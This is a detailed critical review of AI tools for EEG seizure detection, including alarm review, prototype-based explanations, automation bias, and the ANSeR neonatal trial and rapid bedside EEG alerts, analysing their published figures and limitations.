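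In a later pilot with reviewers, neurologists randomly selected 66 recording sessions totalling 889 hours. Two neurologists and three EEG specialists read the sessions without the detector. In the assisted reading, experts judged only the stretches marked by alarms, using a purpose-built display that logged their time. Experts found 59 of 64 seizures (92.19%) with each approach, and no false alarms remained after review. Assisted reading took an average of 7.62 minutes per 24 hours of EEG, compared with about 90 minutes for reading everything.

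The abstract of the journal version, *Continental generalization of a human-in-the-loop AI system for clinical seizure recognition* (2022), repeats the hours, both sensitivities, the false alarm rate and the review times. The AUROC values and the count of 59 out of 64 come from the preprint.

### Were the two readings equally good?

The published counts suggest that the pilot's reference of 64 seizures combined the findings of the two readings. The unassisted readers found 59, and the assisted reading added five that they had missed. By the same arithmetic, the two readings had 54 seizures in common, and each missed five, all of which the other found.

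A reference put together from the two readings would always produce that result. A seizure missed by both would not be counted, so both sensitivities are probably too high. If the two readings missed seizures independently, the expected number missed by both would be 5 × 5 / 54, or about half a seizure, which would hardly matter. But the misses were probably not independent. Yang and colleagues describe the seizures that the readers missed as short, with subtle changes in frequency, and most of those that the detector missed as very brief, so both could easily miss a seizure that is brief and subtle.

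The reference was not independent of the readings either, because apparently the same five people read the sessions unaided, judged the alarms and decided which seizures were real. All five worked at the hospital, and one of the neurologists was an author of the paper. Experts from elsewhere, with different thresholds for calling something a seizure, might have accepted different alarms.

The number of readers also affects the results. Yang and colleagues calculated the 7.62 minutes for one reviewer, but the final decisions came from a majority vote of five. Working from the alarms, one reviewer accepted 15 stretches that the unassisted readers had not labelled, and the panel confirmed only five of them. A hospital with a single reviewer would have recorded the other ten as seizures, about one for every four days of EEG. The unassisted figure of 92% is also a group result. Yang and colleagues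 estimate that a neurologist finds about 85% of seizures on a first reading, and an EEG specialist about 75%. The pilot does not compare one person with the alarms to one person without them, which is the comparison a hospital most needs.

Finally, the tie between assisted and unassisted reading depends on excluding three seizures. The detector missed eight seizures that the unassisted readers marked, but the panel removed three of these from the count because only the video could confirm them. The patients did have those three seizures, and someone who reads the recording with the video would find them. With the three included, the unassisted readers found 62 of 67 seizures (93%), compared with 59 (88%) for assisted reading.

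### Why the pilot did better than the full set

The detector found 77% of seizures in the full set, while assisted reading found 92% in the pilot. Review can only lower the detector's sensitivity, so adding a reviewer cannot explain the higher figure. The detector must have marked at least 59 of the 64 pilot seizures.

The change in reference annotations accounts for about five points of the 15-percentage-point difference. The full set kept the hospital's old annotations, while in the pilot the panel removed three seizures that the detector had missed and added five that it had found. The detector would have scored 54 out of 62, or 87%, in the pilot against the unassisted readers' original marks.

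The other ten could be due to chance. Only 21 of the 66 sessions contained a seizure, and one 24-hour session supplied 17 of the 59 seizures that the unassisted readers found. A detector that happens to suit one such patient will have a high overall detection rate. No single year of the full set came close to 92%. For a hospital considering alarm review, 77% is the safer estimate of the share of seizures the detector will mark, although the old annotations surely contain some errors.

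Even the 77% figure was measured without some of the hardest cases. Yang and colleagues excluded 136 of the hospital's 1,142 annotated sessions because staff had needed the video to be sure of the seizures. They also excluded 20 of 212 patients: 14 with missing electrode data, five with more than 11 seizures a day, and one whose seizures only video could confirm. A ward cannot make the same exclusions, because electrodes come loose in ordinary use and staff cannot know that a seizure needs video confirmation until someone has found it.

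Yang and colleagues call their test prospective, meaning that the model ran on recordings whose labels it had never seen. In clinical research, the word usually means that investigators set out their plan first and then follow patients as they arrive. Every recording in both the pilot and the full set came from the archive. Archived recordings are enough to show that a finished model can handle another hospital's EEG, but not how reviewers would perform during a normal working day, with other duties and a patient waiting for the result.

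### Eight seconds per alarm

If the pilot sessions had the average number of false alarms, the reviewer spent about eight seconds on each one (7.62 minutes divided by 56). That is enough time for an expert to dismiss a chewing artefact, but short for a borderline pattern, which may require checking the minutes before and after. The reviewer presumably rejected most alarms at a glance and spent longer on a few.

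The true average may have been different, because the number of alarms varied a lot. One session of nearly 26 hours took three seconds to review, so it must have had very few alarms. The slowest review took 13 minutes for just under 24 hours of EEG. The paper's interval for false alarms in the full set is 0 to 115 a day.

Real seizures were rare among the alarms. The reviewers accepted 59 seizures in 37 days of recording, or 1.6 a day, so at the average alarm rate they rejected about 35 alarms for each one they accepted. Someone who does this every day may start to reject alarms too quickly, or may trust a doubtful mark because the software made it. The pilot's totals would not reveal wrongly rejected seizures, because a real seizure that the reviewers rejected and the unassisted readers also missed would not be in the reference.

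The saving is large, but "over an order-of-magnitude" depends on the figure of 90 minutes for unassisted reading. Yang and colleagues list a logged time for every assisted session, but for unassisted reading they give ranges: 1 to 1.5 hours per 24-hour recording for a neurologist and 1.5 to 2 hours for an EEG specialist. Readers in other studies were faster. *Automated Long-Term EEG Review*, a test of software-guided reading in intensive care, cites a study in which ordinary reading took 38 minutes per 24 hours and reading guided by a compressed frequency display took eight. Experts reading home recordings in the small German study also needed about 38 minutes per day of EEG. Compared with these readers, the Sydney workflow would be five times as fast rather than twelve. The assisted time is easier to believe, since reviewers in *Automated Long-Term EEG Review* took 9 to 15 minutes per 24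 hours with a different program.

### Trading review time for missed seizures

A lower threshold lets the detector mark more seizures but gives the reviewer more to check. Roy, Kiral and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this trade-off in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence systems for assisting neurologists*. They ran a contest inside IBM in which 87 staff in 25 teams built detectors from Temple's recordings, the same collection later used to train the Sydney model. Five teams submitted valid entries, which the organisers tested on 50 patients whose recordings the teams had never seen.

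None of the five entries reached 75% sensitivity at its lowest false alarm rate. Roy and colleagues took 75% as the level of a human reader. Two teams had included a step that inserted synthetic alarms, with a setting for how many. When Roy and colleagues applied this step to all the entries, four of them passed 75%. The table shows what an expert would have to review per 24 hours of EEG at each setting.

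| Team | False alarms at 75% sensitivity | EEG to review | Highest sensitivity | False alarms at that setting | EEG to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiInsights | 427 | 10 min | 91.6% | 3,295 | 58 min |
| Otameshi | 429 | 10 min | 90.6% | 2,851 | 51 min |
| Team SG | 463 | 11 min | 91.6% | 3,658 | 64 min |
| Ids_cpmp | 1,030 | 20 min | 78.9% | 1,742 | 32 min |

Raising EpiInsights' sensitivity from 75% to 91.6% produces almost eight times as many false alarms. An expert with an hour to spare might accept that. However, as Roy and colleagues point out, the minutes in the table measure the amount of EEG left to review, not the time an expert needs to review it, so the Temple system may not be as competitive with the Sydney one as the table suggests.

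These review times are also very optimistic. They are correct only if each false alarm lasts one second, so that 427 take seven minutes and real seizures take another three. Nobody can recognise a seizure from one second of EEG, and the formal definition for critically ill patients requires ten seconds. At the Sydney pace of eight seconds per alarm, a reviewer would need 57 minutes for 427 false alarms and more than seven hours for 3,295, far longer than reading the whole day's EEG. Review would be faster if many alarms fell on the same screen, but the tenfold savings in the table would still be much smaller.

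The gain in sensitivity is also doubtful. At the highest setting, EpiInsights raised a false alarm every 26 seconds on average, and alarms that frequent would overlap many seizures by chance. The scoring method gives only partial credit when an alarm covers part of a seizure, which limits this effect but may not remove it.

Roy and colleagues call their system patient-specific, which usually means trained on recordings from the patient it will monitor. But their 50 test patients supplied no training data, so the contest tested general detectors at the hospital where they were trained. No expert reviewed the alarms, so the reviewer's acceptance rate is unknown, and 75% and 91.6% are the most that any reviewer could achieve with these detectors. In the Sydney pilot, experts checked real alarms from a model trained on another continent. Despite its faults, the pilot is better evidence of how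 alarm review would work in practice.

The idea of an adjustable setting is still useful. A drug trial that counts every seizure needs high sensitivity, while a clinic that only wants a few typical seizures to examine can save time with fewer alarms. On the same 66 Sydney sessions, the commercial detector Encevis found 40 of the 64 seizures with only seven false alarms a day, though the comparison favoured the Sydney system because the reference included seizures found through that system's own alarms. Roy and colleagues suggest that a hospital could work out how much reading time an insurer pays for and choose the setting that cuts the EEG down to fit. The number of missed seizures would then depend on the budget, and a report that listed only the accepted alarms would not show that any had been missed.

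An average setting also hides large differences between patients. If a detector marks 77% of seizures and catches or misses each one independently, a patient with four seizures has only a 0.3% chance that all four go unmarked. But one person's seizures tend to look alike, so a detector that misses the first may well miss the rest. *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography* followed 10 patients for up to 15 months with electrodes under the skin and used a detector to reduce the manual reading. The detector's median sensitivity was 70.5%, but the middle half of patients ranged from 48% to 94.6%. For some patients it did so badly that the researchers had to read the whole recording. They could tell because they had confirmed seizures to compare with, but a clinic that reviews only alarms would need to read some of each patient's EEG in full to know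 whether the detector suits that patient.

### The machine as second reader

The expert can also read the whole recording first and check the detector's alarms afterwards. The detector then works as a second reader, and an alarm can reveal a seizure that the expert overlooked. The formula changes from a product to a sum:

joint sensitivity = r + (1 − r) × m

Here r is the expert's sensitivity on the first reading, and m is the chance that the detector marks a seizure the expert missed and the expert then accepts it. If the neurologist who finds 85% of seizures unaided worked with a detector and m were 77%, the detector's sensitivity for all seizures in Sydney, together they would find 97%. But seizures that people overlook are likely to be hard for software too, so m may be lower. If m were 40%, the total would be 91%. The total cannot fall below 85% unless the expert withdraws correct marks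 after seeing that the detector left them out.

The Sydney pilot gives a rough idea of how much work it takes to find a missed seizure. Checking all the alarms took 4.7 hours and found five seizures that the first reading had missed, or nearly an hour for each. The panel also had to reject two false candidates for every real seizure. A second check therefore needs a way to settle disputes, and the 7.62 minutes do not include the time this takes.

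How much the five extra seizures matter depends on why the patient is being recorded. The session table shows that the assisted and unassisted readings found seizures in the same 21 sessions, so the extra seizures only raised the count in sessions where the unassisted reading had already found at least one. The count matters more for judging whether a drug works than for deciding whether the patient has epilepsy.

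Every seizure that experts missed when checking only the alarms was in a session where they had found another. A possible compromise is to check the alarms first, then read in full only the recordings with a confirmed seizure. The table compares the workflows on the 66 sessions, assuming that full reading takes 90 minutes per 24 hours of recording. Yang and colleagues did not test the workflows in the last two rows, whose results are calculated from the published session table.

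| Workflow | Expert time | Seizures found, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Check alarms only | 4.7 hours | 59 |
| Read everything | about 56 hours | 59 |
| Check alarms, then read the 21 sessions with a confirmed seizure | about 25 hours | up to 64 |
| Read everything, then check alarms | about 60 hours | up to 64 |

The totals of 64 are a best case, since the reference probably contains only seizures that one reading or the other found. The compromise also has a weakness that the pilot was too small to show. If the detector missed a patient's only seizure, there would be no confirmed alarm, so nobody would read the recording and it would be reported as containing no seizures. With a detector that marks 77% of seizures, this could happen to almost one in four patients who have a single seizure during their stay. Reading everything and then checking the alarms protects these patients, but it takes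 slightly more time than reading without a detector.

The order of the two steps also matters. *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring* instead had three epilepsy specialists read recordings from 20 people both with and without the detector's marks on the screen. When the marks are there from the start, the reader can save time by going straight to them, but the first reading is no longer independent of the detector.

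## Experts who read with a model's suggestion in view

A model can also suggest a label for the stretch of EEG on the screen and show the basis for it. The reader sees the suggestion before making the final decision. Showing the basis is meant to help the reader notice when the suggestion is wrong.

Researchers at Duke University and several hospitals built ProtoPMed-EEG for this kind of reading. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the model and test it with readers in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*. The model sorts EEG segments into the same six categories as SPaRCNet. The continuum in the title is the idea that no sharp border separates seizures from the patterns that resemble them.

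Most methods for explaining a neural network are applied after it has produced an answer, to estimate which parts of the input mattered. Barnett and colleagues object that these methods only approximate the network's reasoning, and that two of them can give different explanations for the same answer. ProtoPMed-EEG instead gets its answer by comparing the new EEG segment with stored examples, called prototypes, and shows the reader the closest ones.

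### From prototypes to a suggestion

The model has 45 prototypes, each a real 50-second segment that at least 20 experts had labelled. Each of the six categories has five prototypes, and each of the 15 possible pairs of categories has one, which represents segments that fall between the two. During training, the prototypes first move freely to wherever they best separate the categories. The software then replaces each one with the nearest real segment, so that there is a recording to show the reader.

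An earlier preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), sets out the calculation for a new segment:

1. The network cuts the 50 seconds into five pieces. SPaRCNet, without its final layer, turns each piece into 255 numbers, which makes a list of 1,275 for the whole segment.
2. It compares this list with the list for each prototype by measuring the angle between them. Lists that point in the same direction count as identical, and lists at right angles have a similarity of zero.
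3. Each prototype has a weight for each category. The network multiplies similarity by weight and adds up the results over all 45 prototypes, which gives a score for each category.
4. It converts the six scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The full display shows the three closest prototypes, how the experts voted on each, and how much each contributed to the score. In a published screenshot, the model labels a segment as lateralised periodic discharges on the basis of these figures, among others:

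| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

The third prototype looks least like the new segment but contributes most because it has the largest weight. The reader can follow this arithmetic but can't see how SPaRCNet's layers, which are as opaque as before, produced a similarity of 0.911. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still have to guess how much features such as wave height or the interval between waves contributed to that similarity.

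The network's measure of similarity was weakest for seizures. Only 31% of a seizure segment's ten nearest neighbours in the test set were also seizures, compared with 87% for generalised periodic discharges. SPaRCNet's figure for seizures was lower, at 23%.

Readers may not find the chosen examples similar either. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, tested this with a related prototype network for the brief discharges between seizures. Four neurologists and a trainee in clinical neurophysiology looked at 100 clear examples and ranked four possible matches for each, without knowing where the matches came from. They ranked the network's match first only 5% of the time, compared with 10% for a random segment with the right label. Yet the network classified 80% of segments correctly, slightly more than the 77% of a standard model.

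Tang and colleagues got much better matches by letting the model search the whole training set instead of a small set of prototypes. Readers ranked that version first 47% of the time, and accuracy barely changed. The readers judged only how similar the examples looked, so the study doesn't show whether better matches lead to better decisions.

### The reader study

Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people to test ProtoPMed-EEG, and eight completed the study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors with training in neurology, stroke, dermatology or neurophysiology. None was an EEG expert, meaning a physician who had finished a fellowship in clinical neurophysiology. The results therefore apply to staff who might look at an EEG when no specialist is available, and provide little evidence of how much the model would help a specialist.

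Each reader classified the same 100 segments twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. The researchers randomised which came first and shuffled the segments between the two stages. With help, readers saw a simpler screen than the full display, showing the segment, one prototype and a bar chart of the model's probabilities. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

Average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it, and every reader improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. Practice explains little of the gain, because the five readers who worked unaided first gained 27 points on average and the three who used the model first gained 20. Weighting the two orders equally still gives a gain of about 23.5 points. The claim that each reader improved significantly is less secure, because for one of them it depends on a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.043.

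| Pattern | Correct without the model | Correct with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 45% | 65% |
| Lateralised periodic discharges | 45% | 68% |
| Generalised periodic discharges | 36% | 68% |
| Lateralised rhythmic delta activity | 55% | 71% |
| Generalised rhythmic delta activity | 53% | 78% |
| Other | 57% | 82% |

Even with the model's help, readers got about a third of the seizures wrong, more than for any other pattern. They called 13% of seizures "other", down from 25% without it. They also mistook fewer generalised periodic discharges for seizures (10%, down from 22%), an error that could lead to treatment the patient doesn't need. Each of these figures is based on about 17 segments.

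The help did not save time. According to Barnett and colleagues' preprint, readers took an average of 32 seconds per segment with the model and 25 without. (The journal version prints these figures as ranges, 32–33 and 25–39 seconds, apparently because a plus-or-minus sign went missing.)

The test was also easier than reading EEGs on a ward, because the researchers chose segments on which experts had largely agreed and included equal numbers of each pattern. About one segment in six was a seizure, a far higher share than on a ward. On the full test set, where seizures were rare, ProtoPMed-EEG had an AUROC of 0.87 for seizures, but the area under its precision–sensitivity curve, roughly its average precision across thresholds, was only 0.25. A reader on a ward would have to reject wrong seizure suggestions far more often than the readers in the study did.

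### Did readers know when to disagree?

Studies of assisted reading can measure three outcomes. Model accuracy is how often the model is right on its own, and assisted accuracy is how often people are right with its help. Appropriate reliance means people accept the model's correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones. A high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the others.

Suppose a model is right on 75 of 100 segments, and two readers who use it each get 71 right:

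| Reader | Correct when the model is right (75 segments) | Correct when the model is wrong (25 segments) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 | 71 |
| B | 55 | 16 | 71 |

Reader A copies nearly all of the model's suggestions, while reader B is much better at spotting the model's mistakes. Suppose both move to a hospital where the model is right on only 50 of 100 segments. If their habits stay the same, A will get about 49 right and B about 69, even though their scores at the first hospital were identical.

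The ProtoPMed-EEG study does not show which of these readers its participants resembled. Neither the article nor the preprint reports the model's accuracy on the 100 segments or separates the answers readers gave when the model was right from those they gave when it was wrong. Readers would have done better to copy every suggestion if the model alone got more than 71 segments right, but if it got fewer, their own judgment must have improved on its suggestions.

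Other results from the study are equally hard to interpret. Pairs of readers gave the same label 62% of the time with help and 47% without. The prototypes may have taught them to recognise the same features, but agreement would also rise if they all copied the same suggestion. No group saw the bar chart of probabilities without a prototype, so the gain may have come entirely from the probabilities. In the survey afterwards, one reader found the probabilities useful, while another wrote that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg". The study is good evidence that the AI assistance as a whole helped non-experts with clear cases, but it provides no evidence that the explanations helped them catch the model's errors.

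### The test at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Barnett and colleagues also ran the model on 1,500 segments from 327 intensive care patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The average AUROC over the six categories was 0.85, compared with 0.91 at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the training recordings came from. The area under the precision–sensitivity curve fell further, from 0.74 to 0.61.

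The mix of patterns differed greatly between the hospitals, with "Other" making up 60% of the Brigham segments but only 22% of those at Massachusetts General. The preprint describes resampling the Brigham segments to match the original mix, so the lower precision probably reflects differences in the recordings, patients or labels. Because of the resampling, the averages may not show how precise the model would be with the Brigham's own mix. They also do not show how it did on seizures.

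This was an external test in that the hospital supplied no training data. But both hospitals are Harvard teaching hospitals in Boston and belong to the same health system. The labels were not fully independent either. Ten experts labelled the Brigham segments, following the same instructions as for the original set. The preprint names nine annotators, six of whom had also played major roles in creating the original labelled dataset and SPaRCNet. The model's performance may therefore partly reflect labelling habits it learned from those six. A hospital with different equipment and different experts would be a harder test.

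Nobody read the Brigham segments with the model's help, so the gain from 47% to 71% has been shown only on one hospital's recordings. A less accurate model gives more wrong advice, and the effect on the gain depends on whether readers notice the errors.

### Automation bias

People often fail to notice when a model's suggestion is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite having evidence that should overrule it. A reader may change a correct answer to match a wrong suggestion, or stop looking once the software gives an answer.

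The closest EEG evidence comes from sleep medicine, where technologists use EEG and other signals to assign a sleep stage to every 30 seconds of the night. In *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025), 16 technologists scored an hour of sleep, recorded both with standard equipment and with a kit that people attach themselves at home. In some sessions, the technologists saw a suggested stage for half of the 30-second stretches, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

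| Recording | Accuracy without suggestions | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equipment | 85.4% | 90.8% | 82.1% |
| Self-applied kit | 81.5% | 88.0% | 74.2% |

Wrong suggestions did more harm on recordings from the self-applied kit, a type most of the technologists had never scored. One human scorer made all the suggestions, though half were labeled on screen as coming from an AI. The label made no significant difference to accuracy.

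These figures probably overstate the effect of the advice. Before the researchers added any errors, the original scorer disagreed with the majority on about a quarter of the stretches, and the researchers counted these as wrong suggestions. These stretches were presumably harder, so technologists would have done worse on them than on the easier stretches, where the suggestion was right, even without the suggestions.

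Experiments with medical images have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

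Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers each read 20 scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

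A model can also mislead experts by missing a finding. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammography, reports that readers performed worse on cases the AI missed. In an EEG display, the equivalent would be a seizure that the model labels "other".

Applying these results to seizure reading is an inference. Mammograms and brain scans are static images, while a seizure evolves over time, and a reader who scrolls back a minute may find evidence against a suggestion. But seizure readers also have to choose between categories that experts dispute, so a confident suggestion could easily sway them. The nurse, the technician and the doctors in the ProtoPMed-EEG study probably had more in common with the inexperienced radiologists than with the very experienced ones, so the staff who gain most from the model's help may also be the least able to recognize its errors.

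Such an error can lead to unnecessary treatment, as happened with routine heart recordings. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the diagnoses printed by built-in software on electrocardiograms in Swedish primary care. The software had wrongly diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders in 89 of 988 patients. Doctors left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they did not need. The study had no group of doctors working without the software, so doctors might have made some of these mistakes anyway.

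### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects individual readings, but readers who rely on the software for months or years may also get worse at reading without it, and trainees who start with it may never learn. Nascimento and Westover (2026), in *The indispensable human factor in EEG-based artificial intelligence*, argue that hospitals will need unaided skill most for unusual cases, such as a seizure with an odd shape or an artefact that imitates one. These are rare in training data, so models handle them badly. Fewer skilled readers would also mean fewer people who can label recordings for the next model. The article is an opinion letter with no measurements, and Westover was a senior author of the ProtoPMed-EEG study.

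In the reader study, all seven people who answered the survey felt they had become better at identifying patterns after the stage with the model. The three readers who had help first averaged 49% when they worked alone two weeks later, compared with 46% for the five who started alone. One assisted session therefore seems to have taught them little, if anything, and did no visible harm. The study had only eight readers and two sessions, so it can't show the effects of years of daily use.

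### Reading first, then seeing the advice

One remedy for automation bias is to hide the suggestion until the reader has recorded an answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's output from the start, while the other gave a provisional answer before seeing it and could then revise that answer. The researchers picked difficult images, on which expert agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.44), about the same as among the EEG experts in the SPaRCNet project.

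Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers afterward, found the AI less useful, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first protected them from bad advice partly by making them discount all of the AI's advice.

Whether that is a good trade depends on who is usually right when the reader and the model disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30 segments, and the model is right on 20 and the reader on ten. A reader who always keeps their own answer gets ten right, while one who always accepts the model's gets 20. If the model is right on only eight, keeping their own answer gets the reader 22 right. Reading first therefore suits specialists, and hospitals where nobody has yet shown that the model works well. For a nurse who is right less than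 half the time alone, reading first could lose much of the model's benefit.

Reading before seeing the model's suggestion need not take longer for single images or segments. The radiologists in the two groups spent about the same time, and the readers in the ProtoPMed-EEG study were slower with the suggestion in view than without it. But with continuous EEG, someone who must read a whole day's recording before seeing any suggestion loses the time that alarm review saves.

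A hospital could limit that drawback by having readers answer before seeing the suggestion on only a random sample of segments. With a reference standard for the sample, it could directly measure how well its staff read unaided, how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the suggestion, and their appropriate reliance on the model. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether unaided skill was declining.

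## Seizure alerts at the bedside

A detector that alerts staff during the recording gives them a chance to stop the seizure, but little time to check whether the alert is correct. The first person to see the alert may be a nurse or an emergency doctor who has never learned to read EEG, and the neurologist who could judge it may be at home.

A wrong alert can also lead to unnecessary treatment, which an expert who corrects the report the next morning is too late to prevent. *Continuous video recording with simultaneous amplitude-integrated EEG monitoring to improve seizure recognition* reports that the Royal London Hospital treats seizures in newborns with phenobarbitone first, then phenytoin or midazolam. Phenobarbitone and midazolam are sedatives that can suppress breathing. They also make patients drowsy, which is one of the signs that lead staff to suspect nonconvulsive seizures.

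### The ANSeR trial

*A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of live alerts at eight neonatal units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. Between February 2015 and February 2017, the units enrolled 264 babies at or near full term who had suspected seizures or a high risk of them. About half had brain injury from a lack of oxygen around birth. The researchers randomly assigned babies within each hospital to EEG monitoring with the detector, ANSeR (Algorithm for Neonatal Seizure Recognition), or EEG monitoring alone. After six exclusions, there were 128 babies in the algorithm group and 130 in the EEG-only group.

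Staff in both groups could see the full EEG from nine electrodes and the compressed amplitude-integrated display. In the ANSeR group, a laptop by the cot also showed the probability of a seizure as a running line. When the probability passed 0.5, an alarm sounded and a red marker appeared on the compressed display. Each hospital treated seizures in its usual way.

Every hour, staff noted on a form whether the baby had had a seizure. Two experts who did not know the baby's group later read the whole recording, and a seizure counted only if their marks overlapped for at least 30 seconds. A baby with seizures counted as recognised if staff marked any hour on the form or gave any antiseizure drug. A seizure hour counted as identified if staff marked it, or gave a drug in that hour or the next. A dose counted as inappropriate if the experts found no seizure in that hour or the hour before.

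| Outcome | With ANSeR | Without ANSeR | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures whom staff recognised | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) | −8.2 (−25.0 to 7.7) |
| Babies without seizures whom staff took to have them | 15 of 96 (15.6%) | 10 of 92 (10.9%) | 4.8 (−4.6 to 14.1) |
| Seizure hours that staff identified | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) | 20.8 (3.6 to 37.1) |
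| Babies with seizures who received an inappropriate drug | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 12 of 38 (31.6%) | 5.9 (−14.0 to 26.3) |
| Babies without seizures who received an inappropriate drug | 10 of 96 (10.4%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) | 6.1 (−0.3 to 13.5) |

ANSeR did not help staff recognise which babies had seizures. Staff who used it did slightly worse than those who didn't, though the difference could easily be due to chance. It did help them identify the hours in which seizures occurred, which the researchers also listed as a primary outcome. The gain was 20.8 percentage points, less than the 25 they had planned the trial to detect.

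The two results are compatible, because a baby counted as recognised after one marked hour or one dose. A baby who has seizures for many hours will probably be recognised without software. All six babies whom staff missed in the ANSeR group, and three of the four missed in the other group, had seizures totalling 40 minutes or less. The alerts seem to have helped staff more with noticing that known seizures were continuing or had come back.

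The gain in seizure hours is less certain than it looks. Staff identified 177 hours in each group, and the percentages differ because the babies without ANSeR had 123 more seizure hours in total. Babies with more seizure hours count more in these percentages, so a few of them could shift the result considerably. Staff also knew which babies had the algorithm, and an alarm may have prompted busy nurses to record seizures they would have noticed without it but not written down. Pavel and colleagues tried to allow for missing forms by also counting drug doses, but not every recognised seizure leads to a dose.

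The benefit was larger at weekends, when staff identified 73% of seizure hours with ANSeR and 37% without it, compared with 64% and 47% on weekdays. Pavel and colleagues suggest that the units had more EEG expertise during the week, and that hospitals with little expertise at any time might gain more than these eight experienced ones. That is plausible, but they made the comparison after the trial, and the weekend hours came from only 23 babies. There was no similar difference between day and night shifts.

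### Effects on newborns' treatment

The trial's results support a weaker claim than Pavel and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithm did not cause unnecessary treatment. Among babies without seizures, ten in the ANSeR group received an inappropriate drug, compared with four in the other group. The confidence interval for the difference only just includes zero, and it also includes an increase of 13 percentage points, so the trial was too small to rule out a harm of that size.

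The trial also did not show that babies monitored with ANSeR had fewer seizures. The median total time in seizure was 32 minutes with ANSeR and 47 minutes without, but the interval for the difference runs from 38 minutes less to 16 minutes more. The outcomes did not include how quickly babies received treatment, although Rennie and colleagues had found long delays in European units.

Faster treatment may not help as much as expected. *Relationship of Neonatal Seizure Burden Before Treatment and Response* examined babies with suspected oxygen deprivation and found that those treated sooner were slightly less likely to respond to the first drug. Doctors may treat the sickest babies first, which would make early treatment look worse than it is. Babies with more seizure activity in their worst hour were also less likely to respond. Whether reducing seizures improves a child's later development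 is still unclear, according to *Questions and Controversies in Neonatal Seizures*.

A 2024 review, *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, described the ANSeR trial as the only published multicentre randomised trial of automated seizure detection in newborns, and no later one seems to have appeared. Pavel and colleagues describe an earlier pilot that randomised 40 babies at one hospital, but staff in one group could see neither the compressed EEG nor the detector, so the pilot could not isolate the detector's effect. Detectors for newborns have gone on sale without a trial of this kind. Innolitics (2025), which reproduces device summaries from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists archived recordings from 713 infants as the clinical evidence for one of them.

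### Rapid EEG and Ceribell's Clarity

That infant software comes from Ceribell, a Californian company better known for a rapid EEG system for adults. A conventional EEG needs a technologist to attach about 20 electrodes. Moutonnet and colleagues also point out that hospitals ration EEG monitoring because too few experts can read it. Ceribell's system consists of a pocket-sized recorder and a disposable headband with ten electrodes that a nurse can put on. The electrodes run around the sides of the head, leaving the top uncovered. The EEG also goes to an online portal, where a neurologist can read it later.

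*Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a study of 164 critically ill patients at five US academic hospitals, in which the median time to get an EEG in place was 5 minutes with a rapid EEG system and 239 minutes with conventional EEG. With the rapid system, physicians' sensitivity for diagnosing seizures rose from 77.8% using clinical signs alone to 100%, and their specificity rose from 63.9% to 89%. The study was not randomised, and the diagnostic comparison was with no EEG, so the improvement does not measure how much seizure-detection software adds.

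Ceribell's software, Clarity, divides the EEG into ten-second pieces, decides whether each one contains seizure activity, and displays the share of the last five minutes that does. The company calls this share the seizure burden, and the figure updates every ten seconds. (In the ANSeR trial, seizure burden meant the number of minutes in seizure.) *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care* gives three thresholds:

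- 10%, or at least 30 seconds of seizure activity in five minutes
- 50%, or at least two and a half minutes
- 90%, or at least four and a half minutes, which triggers an alert for possible status epilepticus

A running average of this kind lags behind the patient's condition. Suppose a continuous seizure begins at 12:00 and the software classifies every piece correctly and immediately. The burden reaches 10% at 12:00:30, and the alert comes at 12:04:30. If the seizure had stopped at 12:02, the burden would have peaked at 40%, stayed there until 12:05, and then fallen to zero by 12:07. Someone who gave a drug at 12:02 could think it had failed and give another. Real notifications can come even later. According to the FDA summary for Ceribell's detection software, reproduced by Innolitics, there may be delays of "up to several minutes" after a seizure begins.

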